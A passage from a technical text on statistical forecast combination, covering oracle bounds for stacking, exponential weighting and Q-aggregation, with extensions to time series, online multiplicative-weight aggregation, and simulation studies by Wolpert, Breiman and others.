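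*Exponential Screening and optimal rates of sparse estimation* (2010) shows that the worst case is a pool of nearly unrelated candidates, and that the error added by choosing weights depends on the number of linearly independent candidates. Choosing weights for thirty forecasters that are all mixtures of the same five adds no more error than choosing weights for those five. Near-duplicates should also add little error when the weights are convex. Since most forecasters in a pool are highly correlated, adding 25 probably increases this error by less than the worst case, but the benefit is likely to be smaller too.

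When noise is low, the formula in the table can understate the remainder. For candidates with a mean square of at most 1, *Exponential Screening* gives a square-root term proportional to σ instead of σ². With thirty independent candidates, 60 observations and a noise variance of 0.04, the remainder is about 0.02, three times what the table's formula gives.

Ordinary least squares with convex weights attains the optimal rate. Lecué (2013), in *Empirical risk minimization is optimal for the convex aggregation problem*, proves this for fixed candidates and bounded outcomes, with new predictor values drawn at random. *Localized Gaussian width of M-convex hulls* (2017) covers both random and fixed predictor values and extends the result to density estimation. A more elaborate method therefore cannot improve the worst-case rate for an analyst who fits convex weights on a separate validation set,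 although another method might have a better constant.

### Exponential weighting and Q-aggregation

Much of aggregation theory concerns two other ways of choosing convex weights. Let R̂ₖ be an unbiased estimate of forecaster k's risk, such as its mean squared error on held-out data. Exponential weighting, in the version that Leung and Barron analysed in 2006, uses

wₖ = exp(−nR̂ₖ/4σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−nR̂ⱼ/4σ²)

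These weights minimise the weighted average of the individual risks plus a penalty for departing from equal weights:

Σₖ wₖR̂ₖ + (4σ²/n) Σₖ wₖ log(Mwₖ)

Neither term depends on how two forecasters' errors move together, so exponential weighting cannot take account of errors that cancel.

Q-aggregation minimises the squared error of the combination plus half the spread of the forecasts around it. By the ambiguity decomposition, this is the same as minimising

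½ × (squared error of the combination) + ½ × (weighted average of the members' squared errors)

Q-aggregation uses the correlations between forecasters, but its objective counts only half of the reduction in error from combining them. Stacking counts the full reduction because it minimises only the squared error of the combination.

The three-model example used earlier to explain the quadratic program shows the difference. The models' mean squared errors were 1.0, 1.4 and 1.5, and only model 3 was worth combining with model 1. Take a noise variance of 0.5 and 60 observations, and treat the error matrix as exact:

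| Method | Weights | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential weighting | (1.00, 0.00, 0.00) | 1.000 |
| Q-aggregation | (0.76, 0, 0.24) | 0.775 |
| Stacking | (0.63, 0, 0.37) | 0.742 |

With 60 observations, exponential weighting is almost the same as selection. With 10, its weights are 0.82, 0.11 and 0.07, so model 2 gets more weight than model 3 even though only model 3 improves the combination. Chen and colleagues make the same criticism and add that the penalty gives some weight to every model, including poor ones. They also argue that Q-aggregation does not fully exploit shrinkage.

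Both methods aim to match the best single candidate, the target with the smaller remainder. *Aggregation of Affine Estimators* (2013) proves a bound for Q-aggregation that holds with high probability, whereas earlier bounds for exponential weighting held only on average over datasets. According to *Optimal learning with Q-aggregation* (2013), the 1/n rate comes from the strong convexity of squared error, and with a linear loss no method can do better than about √(log M/n).

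The choice of target depends on how much combining can reduce the error. With five forecasters and 60 observations, the convex remainder exceeds the single-candidate remainder by about 0.06σ², again ignoring constants. If the best combination improves on the best forecaster by less than that, aiming to match the best single forecaster may give a better forecast. Bunea and colleagues conclude that none of the three targets is always best. They construct a penalised least-squares method that nearly attains all three rates at once, though its bounds multiply the oracle's error by a factor slightly above one.

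### Nested regressions, where stacking always wins

Chen and colleagues compare stacking with selection as analysts practise it, instead of with an oracle. They study M nested least-squares models. Model k has dₖ coefficients and a mean squared error of Rₖ on the training data. Selection keeps the model that minimises

Rₖ + λσ²dₖ/n

With λ = 2 this is Mallows's criterion, which is equivalent here to the Akaike information criterion (AIC). With λ = log n it is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). The candidates also include a null model that always predicts zero.

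Their version of stacking chooses non-negative weights to minimise

R(w) + (2τσ²/n) Σₖ wₖdₖ + ((λ − τ)₊²/λ) × (σ²/n) × D(w)

Here R(w) is the combination's training error, and D(w) is the number of coefficients in the largest model with a positive weight. The analyst sets τ, and (λ − τ)₊ is λ − τ or zero, whichever is larger. The last term stops the stacker from using any model larger than the one that selection would keep. With τ = 0, stacking and selection are the same.

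This looks like a hard optimisation problem, but nesting makes it easy. Every term in model k also appears in all the larger models. The combination therefore multiplies the part that model k adds by cₖ = wₖ + … + w_M, the total weight on model k and all larger models. Non-negative weights mean that these multipliers can never increase from one model to the next. The added parts are orthogonal, so each contributes separately to the training error. If the order did not matter and no size limit applied, the best multiplier would be

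cₖ = 1 − τ × (σ²Δdₖ/n)/ΔRₖ

or zero if this is negative, where Δdₖ is the number of coefficients that model k adds and ΔRₖ is the resulting fall in training error. Pure noise would lower the training error by σ²Δdₖ/n on average, so the fraction estimates how much of the improvement is noise.

If these noise shares rise from one model to the next, the multipliers are already in the right order. Otherwise the algorithm merges neighbouring parts and gives them a joint noise share. This is isotonic regression, which fits a sequence that never decreases. It takes time proportional to the number of models, so an analyst can stack thousands of nested models.

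For example, take 100 observations, a noise variance of 1, λ = 2 and τ = 1:

| Model | Coefficients | Fall in training error | Noise share | Multiplier, selection | Multiplier, stacking | Stacking weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Selection keeps every part with a noise share below 1/λ = 0.5, so it chooses model 2. Stacking keeps the same parts but shrinks them, the noisier one more. If the first two falls in training error were swapped, the noise shares would be 0.4 and 0.1, which is out of order. The joint share would then be 0.08/0.50 = 0.16, so model 2 would get a weight of 0.84 and model 1 none.

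### Shrinkage and the James–Stein estimator

Shrinking helps because noise makes the fitted parts too large on average. The arithmetic is the same as for the earlier demand forecast that was multiplied by 0.8. If the noise shares in the example are exact, the first part has 0.36 of signal and 0.04 of noise, and multiplying it by 0.9 reduces its error from 0.04 to 0.036. The second part has 0.06 of signal and the same amount of noise, and multiplying it by 0.6 reduces its error from 0.04 to 0.024. The total error falls from 0.08 to 0.06, and most of the gain comes from the second part, where the signal is weaker.

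In practice the noise shares are estimates, and an unlucky estimate could shrink a part too much. James and Stein faced the same problem when estimating several unknown means from noisy measurements. They showed that shrinking all the measurements towards zero, by an amount calculated from the measurements themselves, always lowers the total expected squared error if there are at least three means. Applied to one of the parts above, their multiplier is

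1 − (Δdₖ − 2)σ²/(nΔRₖ)

Replacing Δdₖ − 2 with any other number between 0 and 2(Δdₖ − 2) still lowers the risk. Stacking uses τΔdₖ, which is in this range when Δdₖ is greater than 4/(2 − τ).

Theorem 4.1, the main result of Chen and colleagues, has almost the same condition. If τ is between 0 and 2 and every model has at least 4/(2 − τ) more coefficients than the one before, stacking has strictly lower risk than selection for every regression function, noise level and sample size. The proof is harder than for James–Stein because the data determine which parts the algorithm merges and where it stops. Searching among models also adds to the risk of selection, and shrinkage reduces this added risk too.

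A gap of three coefficients is enough if τ is at most 2/3, while τ = 1 requires four. The theorem's accompanying simulations use τ = 1 and a gap of three, so they fall just outside its conditions. Chen and colleagues do not know whether the gap is necessary. A sequence of regressions that adds one predictor at a time does not satisfy the condition, but an analyst could satisfy it by adding predictors in groups of three or four.

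With slightly larger gaps, of at least 5/(2 − τ), the reduction in risk is at least

C × (σ²/n) × d₁²τ(2 − τ)/(d₁ + n‖f‖²/σ²)

where ‖f‖² is the mean square of the true regression function and C is a constant that the paper does not specify. With τ = 1, d₁ = 5, n = 100 and σ² = 1, this is 0.017C when ‖f‖² is 0.1 and only 0.00025C when it is 10. Stacking is therefore guaranteed to beat selection even with a strong signal or a long record, but the guaranteed gain may be too small to matter.

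A second result, Theorem 8.1, compares stacking with an oracle. With τ = λ = 1, the risk of the stacked model is at most

(lowest risk of any fixed non-negative weights) + 4σ² × (expected number of models used)/n

The theorem does not require a minimum gap between the models. Its oracle is at least as good as the best convex combination, because the oracle's weights do not have to sum to one. The number of models with positive weight can be much smaller than the number of candidates. In one experiment with nested regressions, Breiman found that an average of about 3.1 of the 40 models had positive weight. At that number, the remainder for 60 observations would be 0.21σ², compared with 2.7σ² if all 40 had positive weight. Breiman chose his weights by cross-validation, so his count only suggests what the penalised version would do. Chen and colleagues have not proved a bound below M on the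 expected number of models with positive weight.

Theorem 4.1 may also leave out part of the benefit of stacking, because it limits the stacker to models no larger than the selected one. In another of Breiman's experiments, the stacked tree had 33 internal nodes and the best single tree had 22. Chen and colleagues show that with a different penalty, which increases with each model used, the stacked model is always at least as large as the one that AIC selects. They do not prove that this version has lower risk than selection.

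### Which conditions newer theory removes

These theorems assume a fixed design, meaning that the predictor values are not random and risk is the expected error at those same values. A forecaster usually needs predictions for new values. Chen and colleagues use a penalty because cross-validation error is not an unbiased estimate of risk in a fixed design. They regard the penalty as a small departure from Breiman's method because it and cross-validation select models similarly in large samples under certain conditions. This similarity makes it plausible, but does not prove, that cross-validated weights would behave the same way.

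The analyst must also choose the sequence of models without using the outcomes. Stepwise regression and decision trees use the outcomes to choose their terms, so the theorems cover them only if the analyst sets aside separate data for that step. The noise must be Gaussian with a known variance. In the example above, an analyst who believed the variance was 2 instead of 1 would double the noise shares to 0.2 and 0.8 and drop the second part. The error would rise from 0.06 to 0.10, which is worse than the 0.08 from selection with the correct variance.

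Recent work removes the requirement that the models be nested, but only for comparisons with an oracle. *Mallows-type model averaging* (Peng, 2025) proves finite-sample bounds for convex combinations of any least-squares models. The noise needs only a finite fourth moment, and an estimate can replace the known variance in the criterion. *Optimal rates for aggregation of affine estimators* (Peng, 2026) gives the remainder in that result as the smaller of M²/n and √(M/n), up to a constant. Ignoring the constant, this is 0.29 for M = 5 models and n = 60 observations, compared with 0.08 for fixed candidates.

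*Optimal bounds for aggregation of affine estimators* (2014) left open whether fitting the models and the weights on the same data worsens the rate when the pool has fewer than √n models. Peng's 2026 paper proves that it does not for affine estimators, whose fitted values are a fixed linear function of the outcomes plus a constant. The remainder is the same as for fixed candidates, apart from constants. The weights are convex and minimise the training error plus 2σ²/n times the weighted average of the models' effective numbers of coefficients. Like Hansen and Racine's theorem, the result excludes neural networks and boosted trees, which are not affine.

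The design is still fixed, and the criterion still includes the noise variance. The noise no longer has to be Gaussian, but its tails must be about as thin as a Gaussian's. Neither of Peng's papers proves that a combination has strictly lower risk than a model selected from the same data, so Theorem 4.1 has no counterpart for a pool that mixes different kinds of models.

With p predictors, an analyst could fit a regression on every subset and combine all 2ᵖ models. Peng's 2025 paper also shows that no method can always match the best such combination, even in large samples with unrelated predictors and Gaussian noise. As p grows, any method's risk is, in the worst case, at least about 2 log p times that of the best combination, or roughly 6 times for 20 predictors. An analyst who knows roughly which predictors matter most can avoid this problem with a nested sequence of models that adds predictors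 in that order.

*Neural means and kernel corrections for operator learning* (2026) gives a finite-sample guarantee for convex weights chosen on an independent validation set, if the models' relative errors are bounded. Unlike Chen and colleagues' theorems, the guarantee allows neural networks and does not require a known noise variance. But like Lecué's result, it treats the models as fixed, so it covers only a single split with no refitting afterwards. Neither result covers the usual procedure, which uses several folds and a final refit.

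## What survives when the data are a time series

The proofs of the oracle theorems use independence in two places and assume a fixed distribution. Correlated errors, overlapping test windows and drift invalidate different steps.

The first step treats a model's average held-out loss as an unbiased estimate of its risk. Davies and van der Laan (2012), in *Optimal Spatial Prediction Using Ensemble Machine Learning*, point out that this requires independent training and validation sets. Write the outcome as y = g + ε, where g is the best possible forecast and ε is noise. The expected squared error of a forecast f is then

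E(y − f)² = E(ε²) + E(g − f)² − 2E(εf)

With independent data the last term is zero, because the training data contain no information about ε. If the model trained on neighbouring days with similar noise, the term lowers its measured error, especially for flexible models. Training only on the past removes the unfair part of this advantage, which comes from later days. Yesterday's noise may still help to predict today's, but a real forecaster will have yesterday's data too.

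The second step uses Bernstein's inequality to bound how far an average of independent losses is likely to be from its mean. Suppose the daily difference between two models' losses has a correlation of 0.9 from one day to the next, and the correlation decays geometrically over longer gaps. The average over many days then has 19 times the variance it would have if the days were independent, so 1,900 days give about as precise an average as 100 independent days. Overlapping test windows create such correlation even when the daily shocks are independent. Davies and van der Laan note that versions of Bernstein's inequality exist for some weakly dependent data, which might repair this step.

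Drift does more damage because it changes the oracle. If two forecasts have uncorrelated errors with standard deviations of 1 and 2, the best weight on the first is 0.8. If a new electricity tariff swaps the standard deviations halfway through the record, the best weight becomes 0.2. An analyst who keeps 0.8 gets an error variance of 2.6 in the second half, compared with 1.25 for equal weights. Equal weights are the best fixed weights over the whole record, but not in either half.

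The oracle can also change without drift. For example, boosted trees may forecast worse than exponential smoothing when trained on 100 days of data and better when trained on 1,000. In that case the past is still informative about the future. Qu, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging*, observe that no method can guarantee the coverage of a prediction interval if the distribution can change freely. The same limit applies to weights, because a forecaster that has done well may not continue to do so.

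### Replacing independence with time order

Benkeser, Lendle and colleagues (2016), in *Online Cross-Validation-Based Ensemble Learning*, repair the first two steps by redefining risk. They use rolling-origin evaluation with one-step forecasts and define the risk at each step as the expected loss given the past. The recorded loss minus this risk then has mean zero given the past, so the running total of these differences is a martingale, a process whose expected next value, given its past, is its current value. A martingale inequality can therefore replace Bernstein's.

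Two later papers build on this idea. Ecoto, Bibaut and Chambaz (2021), in *One-step ahead sequential Super Learning from short times series*, allow many units in each period, such as cities in a year. Susmann and Chambaz (2023), in *Quantile Super Learning for independent and online settings*, adapt the method to quantile forecasts. The table gives the guarantees for K algorithms and t time steps, ignoring constants.

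| Result | Loss | Factor on the oracle's excess risk | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benkeser and colleagues | Squared error | 1 + 2δ | (log t)² × (1 + log K)/t |
| Benkeser and colleagues | Any bounded loss | 1 | √(log(1 + K)/t) |
| Ecoto and colleagues | Squared error | 1 + 2δ | log(K log t)/t |
| Susmann and Chambaz | Quantile loss | 1 | log(K log t)/√t |

The result in the first row omits a term that equals zero with probability approaching one. It requires the oracle's excess risk to shrink more slowly than 1/t, and the realised excess risks to stay within a slowly widening range around their expected values.

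All four results need bounded losses and some form of stationarity. Benkeser and colleagues assume that the next observation depends on the past only through a summary, such as the last four weeks, and that this dependence never changes. The series can still be strongly autocorrelated. Ecoto and colleagues assume only that the best forecasting rule stays the same, so droughts may become more frequent as long as the expected cost of a given drought does not change. Susmann and Chambaz assume that the relationship between the predictors and the quantile is stable, and that enough probability lies close to the quantile to locate it.

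These theorems cover choosing one algorithm. Like the theorems for independent data, they extend to convex weights only on a finite grid, where each grid point counts as an algorithm. With 27 base forecasters and weights in steps of 0.05, K rises from 27 to about 5.6 trillion, and its natural logarithm rises from 3.3 to 29. Benkeser and colleagues say their results extend to convex weights but don't prove this separately. They also update the weights with small gradient steps instead of solving for the minimizing weights each time.

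Susmann and Chambaz state their remainder as log(log t)/√t, which holds only when K, the number of algorithms, is fixed. If the grid of weights gets finer as a power of t, the rate is log t/√t. Even with K fixed, the shorter formula understates the remainder for ordinary samples. At 1,000 time steps it gives 0.06, while the expression in their proof, log(8K log t)/√t, gives 0.18 for six algorithms.

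The guarantee also covers only past forecasts. When the analyst chooses an algorithm at time t, the theorem bounds the average risk of that algorithm's forecasts from time 1 to t. It does not directly bound the risk of the next forecast, or of the forecasts the analyst issued while switching between algorithms. Stationarity makes a good record informative about the next period, but bounding the next forecast's risk requires a further argument.

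The martingale argument also requires each outcome to be known before the next forecast is made. Someone who forecasts 14 days ahead every day has 13 earlier forecasts still unresolved. Treating each non-overlapping window as a single observation makes the argument valid again, but leaves far fewer time steps.

Benkeser and colleagues tested their method on weekly hepatitis A reports from American states, with nine logistic regressions that used data from up to four earlier weeks. Convex weights had the lowest loss over the forecasts from 1968 to 2011. On the final 1,000 reports, which they had set aside, the single regression chosen by selection did slightly better than the convex weights. The regressions were closely related, so combining them could improve the forecasts only a little.

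### Many cities and few years

Ecoto and colleagues wanted to predict what droughts would cost Caisse Centrale de Réassurance, a French reinsurer with a state guarantee. Clay soil shrinks as it dries, which cracks buildings, and insurers pay for the damage if the government has declared a natural disaster in the city. The record covers only 23 years, 1995 to 2017, but it contains 24,663 declarations.

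Their theorem tries to make up for the lack of years with the number of cities. A graph links cities whose costs may depend on each other in the same year, either because they are close together or because they belong to the same federation of municipalities. Let A be the number of cities and d be one plus the largest number of links that any city has. For squared error, a second bound has a remainder of order

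(t × d/A) × log(K log(A/(td)))

This bound gets worse with more years, which Ecoto and colleagues attribute to their method of proof. It improves on the bound in the table when t² is at most about A/(118d) and t is at most about A/(61d).

France has about 36,000 cities, and a federation contains about 30 on average. With d = 30, the second bound is the better one for up to three years. For it to be better over 23 years, A/d would have to be about 62,500, more than the number of cities in France. The bound in the table is also uninformative here, because with 27 algorithms, 23 years and costs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, its remainder exceeds 50, while excess risk cannot exceed 1. The evidence for the method in this application therefore has to come from its predictions.

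The 27 base algorithms included linear regressions, tree ensembles, nearest-neighbour methods and neural networks, and about 430 variables described each city. Ecoto and colleagues used 48 stackers to combine the algorithms, then added another stacker on top. One version of this top stacker selected one of the 48, and the other fitted convex weights to them.

| Top stacker | Average ratio of predicted to actual cost | Lowest ratio (2016) | Highest ratio (2012) |
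|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 106% | 67% | 164% |
| Convex weights | 112% | 70% | 180% |

The convex version gave positive weight to the same four stackers every year from 2007 to 2017, and selection always picked one of those four. The reinsurer's experts found the predictions very satisfactory for the costliest years. Still, overestimates offset underestimates in an average ratio, and the paper does not compare these totals with an equal-weight average or with the base algorithms. Past data did not reveal what made the extreme years unusual, which was a very high cost per declaration in 2016 and a very low one in 2012.

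Drift was also a concern, because the government regularly revises its criteria for declaring a disaster and the climate may have changed. Ecoto and colleagues tried giving more weight to past observations whose soil moisture resembled that of the year they wanted to predict. Any benefit was smaller than the variability this weighting added.

### Leave-one-out weights with correlated errors

Hansen and Racine's theorem on leave-one-out averaging covers convex weights directly, but it assumes a random sample. Zhang, Wan and Zou (2013), in *Model averaging by jackknife criterion in models with dependent data*, extended it to time series, allowing correlated errors and regressions that include past values of the outcome. The ratio of the fitted combination's squared error to the oracle's still tends to one, but the result gives no convergence rate or finite-sample bound.

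Leaving out a single day works even when the neighbouring days have similar noise. The term −2E(εf) is no longer zero, but for least squares it is small in long records. In a regression with d coefficients and fixed predictors, its average size is at most about 2d(λ − σ²)/n, where σ² is the noise variance and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the noise covariance matrix. If all the models are wrong, the oracle's error shrinks more slowly than 1/n and eventually becomes much larger than this term.

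"Eventually" can require a long series. Suppose the noise has variance 1 and a day-to-day correlation of 0.9, so λ is close to 19. For a regression with five slowly changing predictors, leave-one-out validation could understate the squared error by up to 0.9, nearly the whole noise variance, with 200 observations, and by up to 0.009 with 20,000. Rolling windows are therefore safer in a short series than this theorem might suggest.

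### Choosing how much the weights may vary

In *Theoretical Guarantees of Learning Ensembling Strategies with Applications to Time Series Forecasting*, Hasson, Maddix and colleagues (2023) use validation data to choose how much a stacker's weights vary by series, horizon step and quantile. They train the base forecasters on one part of the data, fit each stacker's weights on a second and choose among the stackers on a third.

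Their theorem bounds the chosen stacker's expected loss by (1 + 2δ) times that of the best stacker in the family, plus a remainder. The family may be infinite if a fixed number of parameters describes it. With suitable settings, the remainder is of order log n/√n for n validation observations. The factor (1 + 2δ) multiplies the whole expected loss, including the unavoidable noise, not just the excess risk.

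Hasson and colleagues present this as a stronger result than the super learner theorem because it doesn't need a grid of possible weights. But their theorem compares fitted stackers with one another, which is an easier comparison than the super learner theorem's, between fitted weights and the best possible weights. If the family contains just one stacker, their theorem doesn't show how well that stacker's weights were fitted. It can also compare the stacker with base forecasters, but only those the stacker beat on the validation data.

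The theorem assumes independent observations, and Hasson and colleagues say it does not apply directly to forecasting. The theorem still motivated their forecasting method, which has four tuning parameters. Three penalise variation in the weights across series, horizon steps and quantiles, and the fourth penalises the size of the weights. For each setting of these parameters, the method fits the weights on one window and scores them on the next. It keeps the best setting, refits the weights on the second window, and forecasts a third.

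They tested it with six base forecasters on five datasets. The table gives the average quantile loss over five runs, where lower is better.

| Method | Electricity | Kaggle | M4 daily | Traffic | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.062 | 0.156 | 0.043 | 0.146 | 0.387 |
| Selection | 0.056 | 0.120 | 0.033 | 0.099 | 0.334 |
| Weights vary freely | 0.048 | 0.198 | 0.028 | 0.099 | 0.337 |
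| Penalties chosen by validation | 0.049 | 0.166 | 0.027 | 0.094 | 0.319 |

On four datasets, the method's loss was 18 to 38 percent lower than that of equal weights. On the Kaggle data, it did 7 percent worse than equal weights and 38 percent worse than selection. Free weights did worse still, so the penalties probably limited the overfitting without removing it. Each dataset had only one test window, and the five runs measure how much results vary with the randomness of training, not from one period to another.

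In further experiments, Hasson and colleagues added noise to the base forecasts and increased it along the horizon. On the electricity data, the loss from equal weights rose ninefold to 0.567, while the loss from their method rose only to 0.059. They used the same noise in every window, so the experiment tests whether the stacker can learn stable differences between forecasters, but not what happens when those differences change.

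### Online aggregation without a model of the data

Online aggregation, by contrast, allows any sequence of outcomes, even one that an opponent picked to defeat the forecaster. Susmann and Chambaz note that the sequential super learner is the same algorithm as that literature's "Follow the Leader", which always uses whatever would have worked best so far. This algorithm can fail badly without stationarity.

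Suppose forecaster A has daily losses of 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and forecaster B has daily losses of 0.5, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. From the second day, the forecaster with the lower total so far always loses 1 that day. Over 100 days, A loses 50 and B loses 49.5, but selecting the forecaster with the lower total each day leads to a loss of at least 99.

The multiplicative update avoids such abrupt switches. It starts from equal weights and, after each outcome, reduces each forecaster's weight according to its loss:

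wₜ₊₁,ᵢ = wₜ,ᵢ exp(−ηℓₜ,ᵢ) / Σⱼ wₜ,ⱼ exp(−ηℓₜ,ⱼ)

Here ℓₜ,ᵢ is forecaster i's loss on day t, and the learning rate η sets how quickly the weights respond. The weights are always convex. Regret is the combination's total loss minus that of the best single forecaster in hindsight. For squared error, with outcomes and forecasts between 0 and 1 and η = 1/2, the regret after any number of days is at most

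2 log M

where M is the number of forecasters. The proof is short. Let Lₜ,ᵢ be forecaster i's total loss up to day t, and let Wₜ = Σᵢ exp(−Lₜ,ᵢ/2), so that W₀ = M.

1. By the update rule, Wₜ/Wₜ₋₁ is the weighted average of exp(−ℓₜ,ᵢ/2) over the forecasters.
2. The function exp(−(y − f)²/2) is concave in f on this range, so its value at the combined forecast is at least that average.
3. Multiplying over T days shows that exp(−L/2) is at least W_T/M, where L is the combination's total loss.
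4. W_T is at least exp(−L_T,ᵢ/2) for every i, so taking logarithms gives L ≤ L_T,ᵢ + 2 log M.

None of these steps involves probability, so the bound holds for correlated, drifting or adversarial data. It also covers the forecasts the analyst actually issued. For other convex losses between 0 and 1, a suitable η gives a bound of √(T log M/2). In the example where selection lost at least 99, the multiplicative update would lose at most about 55.

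The benchmark is the best single forecaster, as it was for exponential weighting with independent data. To compete with the best fixed convex weights instead, the analyst can replace ℓₜ,ᵢ with 2(fₜ − yₜ)fₜ,ᵢ, the slope of the combination's squared error with respect to the weight on forecaster i. The regret bound then becomes √(2T log M). With five forecasters and a year of daily forecasts, the bound is 3.2 against the best single forecaster and 34 against the best fixed weights. If demand can vary over a range of 100 megawatts, the bounds come to about 88 and 940 squared megawatts a day. A forecaster who typically misses by 6 megawatts has a squared error of about 36, less than half the smaller figure. After ten years, the smaller figure falls to 9.

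A combination can have low regret and still have high error. If every forecaster predicts 20 megawatts too low every day, the combination does too, and its regret is zero.

Low regret also doesn't guarantee a quick response to a break. Suppose A typically misses by 5 megawatts and B by 20 for 400 days, and then their error sizes swap. On the 0-to-1 scale, their squared errors before the break are 0.0025 and 0.04. With η = 1/2, B's weight falls to about 0.0005 by the time of the break, and the two weights become equal again only after another 400 days. Each forecaster has a total loss of 17 over the 800 days, so the theorem guarantees a total loss of at most 18.4, while switching from A to B on the day of the break would have given a total loss of 2.

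Selection based on the whole record would also take 400 days to switch. Selection based on only the latest 60 days would switch after about 30, but its choices would be noisier in stable periods. Moving all the weights slightly towards equality each day also speeds up recovery, but it makes the forecasts somewhat less accurate when nothing changes.

Susmann and Chambaz compared stacking with two online aggregation methods, the multiplicative update and a variant called Bernstein online aggregation. They predicted solar irradiance, the sunlight reaching the ground, at seven American locations by combining six quantile forecasters, which used 50 weather-model forecasts issued a day ahead. They trained the forecasters on data from 2017 to 2019, then retrained them every day during 2020. The table averages the results over the seven locations.

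| Method | Loss, 10% quantile | Loss, median | Loss, 90% quantile | Coverage of 80% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 16.1 | 28.1 | 12.1 | 80.4% |
| Multiplicative update | 16.5 | 28.2 | 12.6 | 81.3% |
| Bernstein online aggregation | 16.4 | 28.0 | 12.3 | 84.4% |

Stacking had the lowest loss, or tied for it, in 30 of 49 combinations of location and quantile, but the differences were only a few percent. It has no learning rate to tune, but it requires solving an optimisation problem every day. The other two methods update their weights with a formula. The comparison covers a single year and does not include an equally weighted combination.

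The simulations give some idea of when dependence starts to matter. They combined forecasters over 1,000 time steps with autocorrelated noise. When the correlation between neighbouring steps was 0.9, stacking had the lowest loss for the median, at 0.34 compared with 0.36 for the multiplicative update. At a correlation of 0.99, the update had the lower loss, at 0.56 compared with 0.58 for stacking. With noise that persistent, an average over 1,000 steps is about as informative as an average over five independent steps.

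## Simulations and laboratory tests of stacking

In a controlled experiment, researchers either know the process that generated the data or hold back a test set from the same source. They can then measure how much stacking improves on selection at ordinary sample sizes, where the oracle bounds are too loose to help. None of the experiments in this section involves a time series with correlated errors or a drifting distribution, so they test stacking under conditions close to those the theorems assume. Several also do not compare stacking with equal weights.

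### Stackers that learn from patterns in the errors

Wolpert ran two experiments, neither with convex weights. The stacker was a nearest-neighbour rule, which predicts the output for a new input by averaging the outputs of the most similar recorded inputs.

One task was to predict how an English speaker would pronounce the middle letter of a seven-letter window of text. The first 1,024 words of the data gave 5,114 training windows, and the next 439 gave 2,189 test windows. Each of the three base learners took only one letter of the window as input.

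| Learner | Correct test windows | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the letter before the middle one | 507 | 23% |
| Sees the middle letter | 1,520 | 69% |
| Sees the letter after the middle one | 540 | 25% |
| Stacker | 1,926 | 88% |

Selection would have kept the learner that used the middle letter, which must give the same answer for the "c" in "cat" and the "c" in "cell". The stacker can assign them different sounds because the third learner's prediction depends on whether the next letter is "a" or "e". It can also choose a sound that none of the three learners predicted, which a weighted vote cannot do.

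Much of the 19-percentage-point gain probably comes from using three letters instead of one. Wolpert wanted to test whether stacking could combine incomplete information and did not try to beat a single learner that saw all seven letters.

The other experiment used only one base learner, which drew straight lines between neighbouring data points. The stacker used the learner's held-out errors to estimate its error at a new point, and Wolpert subtracted half of that estimate from the learner's prediction. He repeated this for 1,000 random cubic curves, with 100 training points and 100 test points each. On average, the squared error was 1.93 times as large without the correction as with it. For curves made of sine waves and exponentials, the average ratio was 2.02.

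The correction also reduced the average squared error, by at least seven standard errors for both kinds of curve. This check matters because an average ratio can be misleading. If the correction halved the squared error in half the cases and doubled it in the others, the average ratio would be 1.25 even though neither method was better overall.

The ratio reached 50 in some versions with quadratic curves. A straight line that meets the curve ax² + bx + c at x₁ and x₂ differs from it at a point q by a(q − x₁)(q − x₂), up to sign. Wolpert gave the stacker q − x₁ and q − x₂ as inputs, so it only had to learn a simple surface. The data also had no noise, so every held-out error came from the learner's bias. Errors in electricity forecasts, however, are partly noise, which no stacker can predict.

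Wolpert also explained how a flexible stacker can reduce accuracy. Suppose a learner is right 70 percent of the time, and whenever it is wrong, the correct answer is one particular alternative. A stacker that relies on a single similar case from the record will switch to the alternative 30 percent of the time and be right only 58 percent of the time. With three similar cases it will be right 61 percent of the time, and with hundreds it will almost always keep the learner's answer. In unfinished work on DNA sequences, Wolpert and two colleagues got their best results from stackers that averaged over several hundred neighbours. Fitting linear weights averages over even more cases, because it uses the whole record to estimate a few numbers.

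### Nested models and the strength of the signal

Breiman grew a large regression tree and pruned it step by step to get 50 nested trees. Stacking these trees produced a tree larger than the best single one.

A stacked tree can be larger than a single tree because its forecast for a small group also uses data from the larger groups that contain it, which Breiman called "gathering strength". Suppose a large tree places tomorrow in a group of 5 similar days with average demand of 120 megawatts, and a smaller tree places it in a group of 40 days, including those 5, with an average of 100. Used alone, the trees would forecast 120 and 100 megawatts. Stacking them with weights of 0.3 on the large tree and 0.7 on the smaller one gives a forecast of 106.

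The weights summed to 0.96 for the trees. Chen and colleagues report sums of only 0.7 to 0.9 for the 40 linear regressions that Breiman stacked on simulated data. Those weights were clearly not convex, and some of their benefit may have come from shrinking the forecasts towards zero.

Breiman wrote that the stacked predictor "appears to almost always have lower prediction error" than the one selected by cross-validation. He said "appears" because there was no general proof. Stacking ridge regressions gave similar but weaker results, which would make sense if shrinkage was an important source of the gain, since ridge regression already shrinks its coefficients.

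Chen and colleagues accompanied their theorem with simulations that show how the gain depends on the strength of the signal. Each dataset had 1,000 observations and 150 uncorrelated predictors. The 50 nested regressions used the first 3 predictors, the first 6, and so on up to all 150. The outcome depended on the first 35 or the first 60 predictors, in some versions with added nonlinear terms, and the noise had a standard deviation of 3. Chen and colleagues varied the root mean square of the signal from 1 to 5 and ran each experiment 3,000 times.

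The simulations compared stacking with selection by AIC, exponential weighting, Q-aggregation, and the single model with the lowest expected error, which an analyst could identify only by knowing the truth. Stacking had a lower error than the first three methods in nearly all cases. When the signal was weak, it also beat the best single model, while exponential weighting and Q-aggregation did not. The differences shrank as the signal grew stronger. Results were similar when the noise was not Gaussian and when the predictor values were random.

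A simple calculation shows why the gain fades. In the version with 35 relevant predictors and no nonlinear terms, suppose the predictors contribute equally to the signal. The best single model then has 36 coefficients, and estimating them adds an expected error of 36 × 9/1,000 = 0.324, whatever the strength of the signal. If S is the mean square of the signal, multiplying the model's forecasts by S/(S + 0.324) also multiplies the expected error by that factor. The table shows the calculated errors and those for equal weights on all 50 models.

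| Root mean square of the signal | Best single model | Same model with ideal shrinkage | Equal weights on all 50 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.324 | 0.245 | 0.480 |
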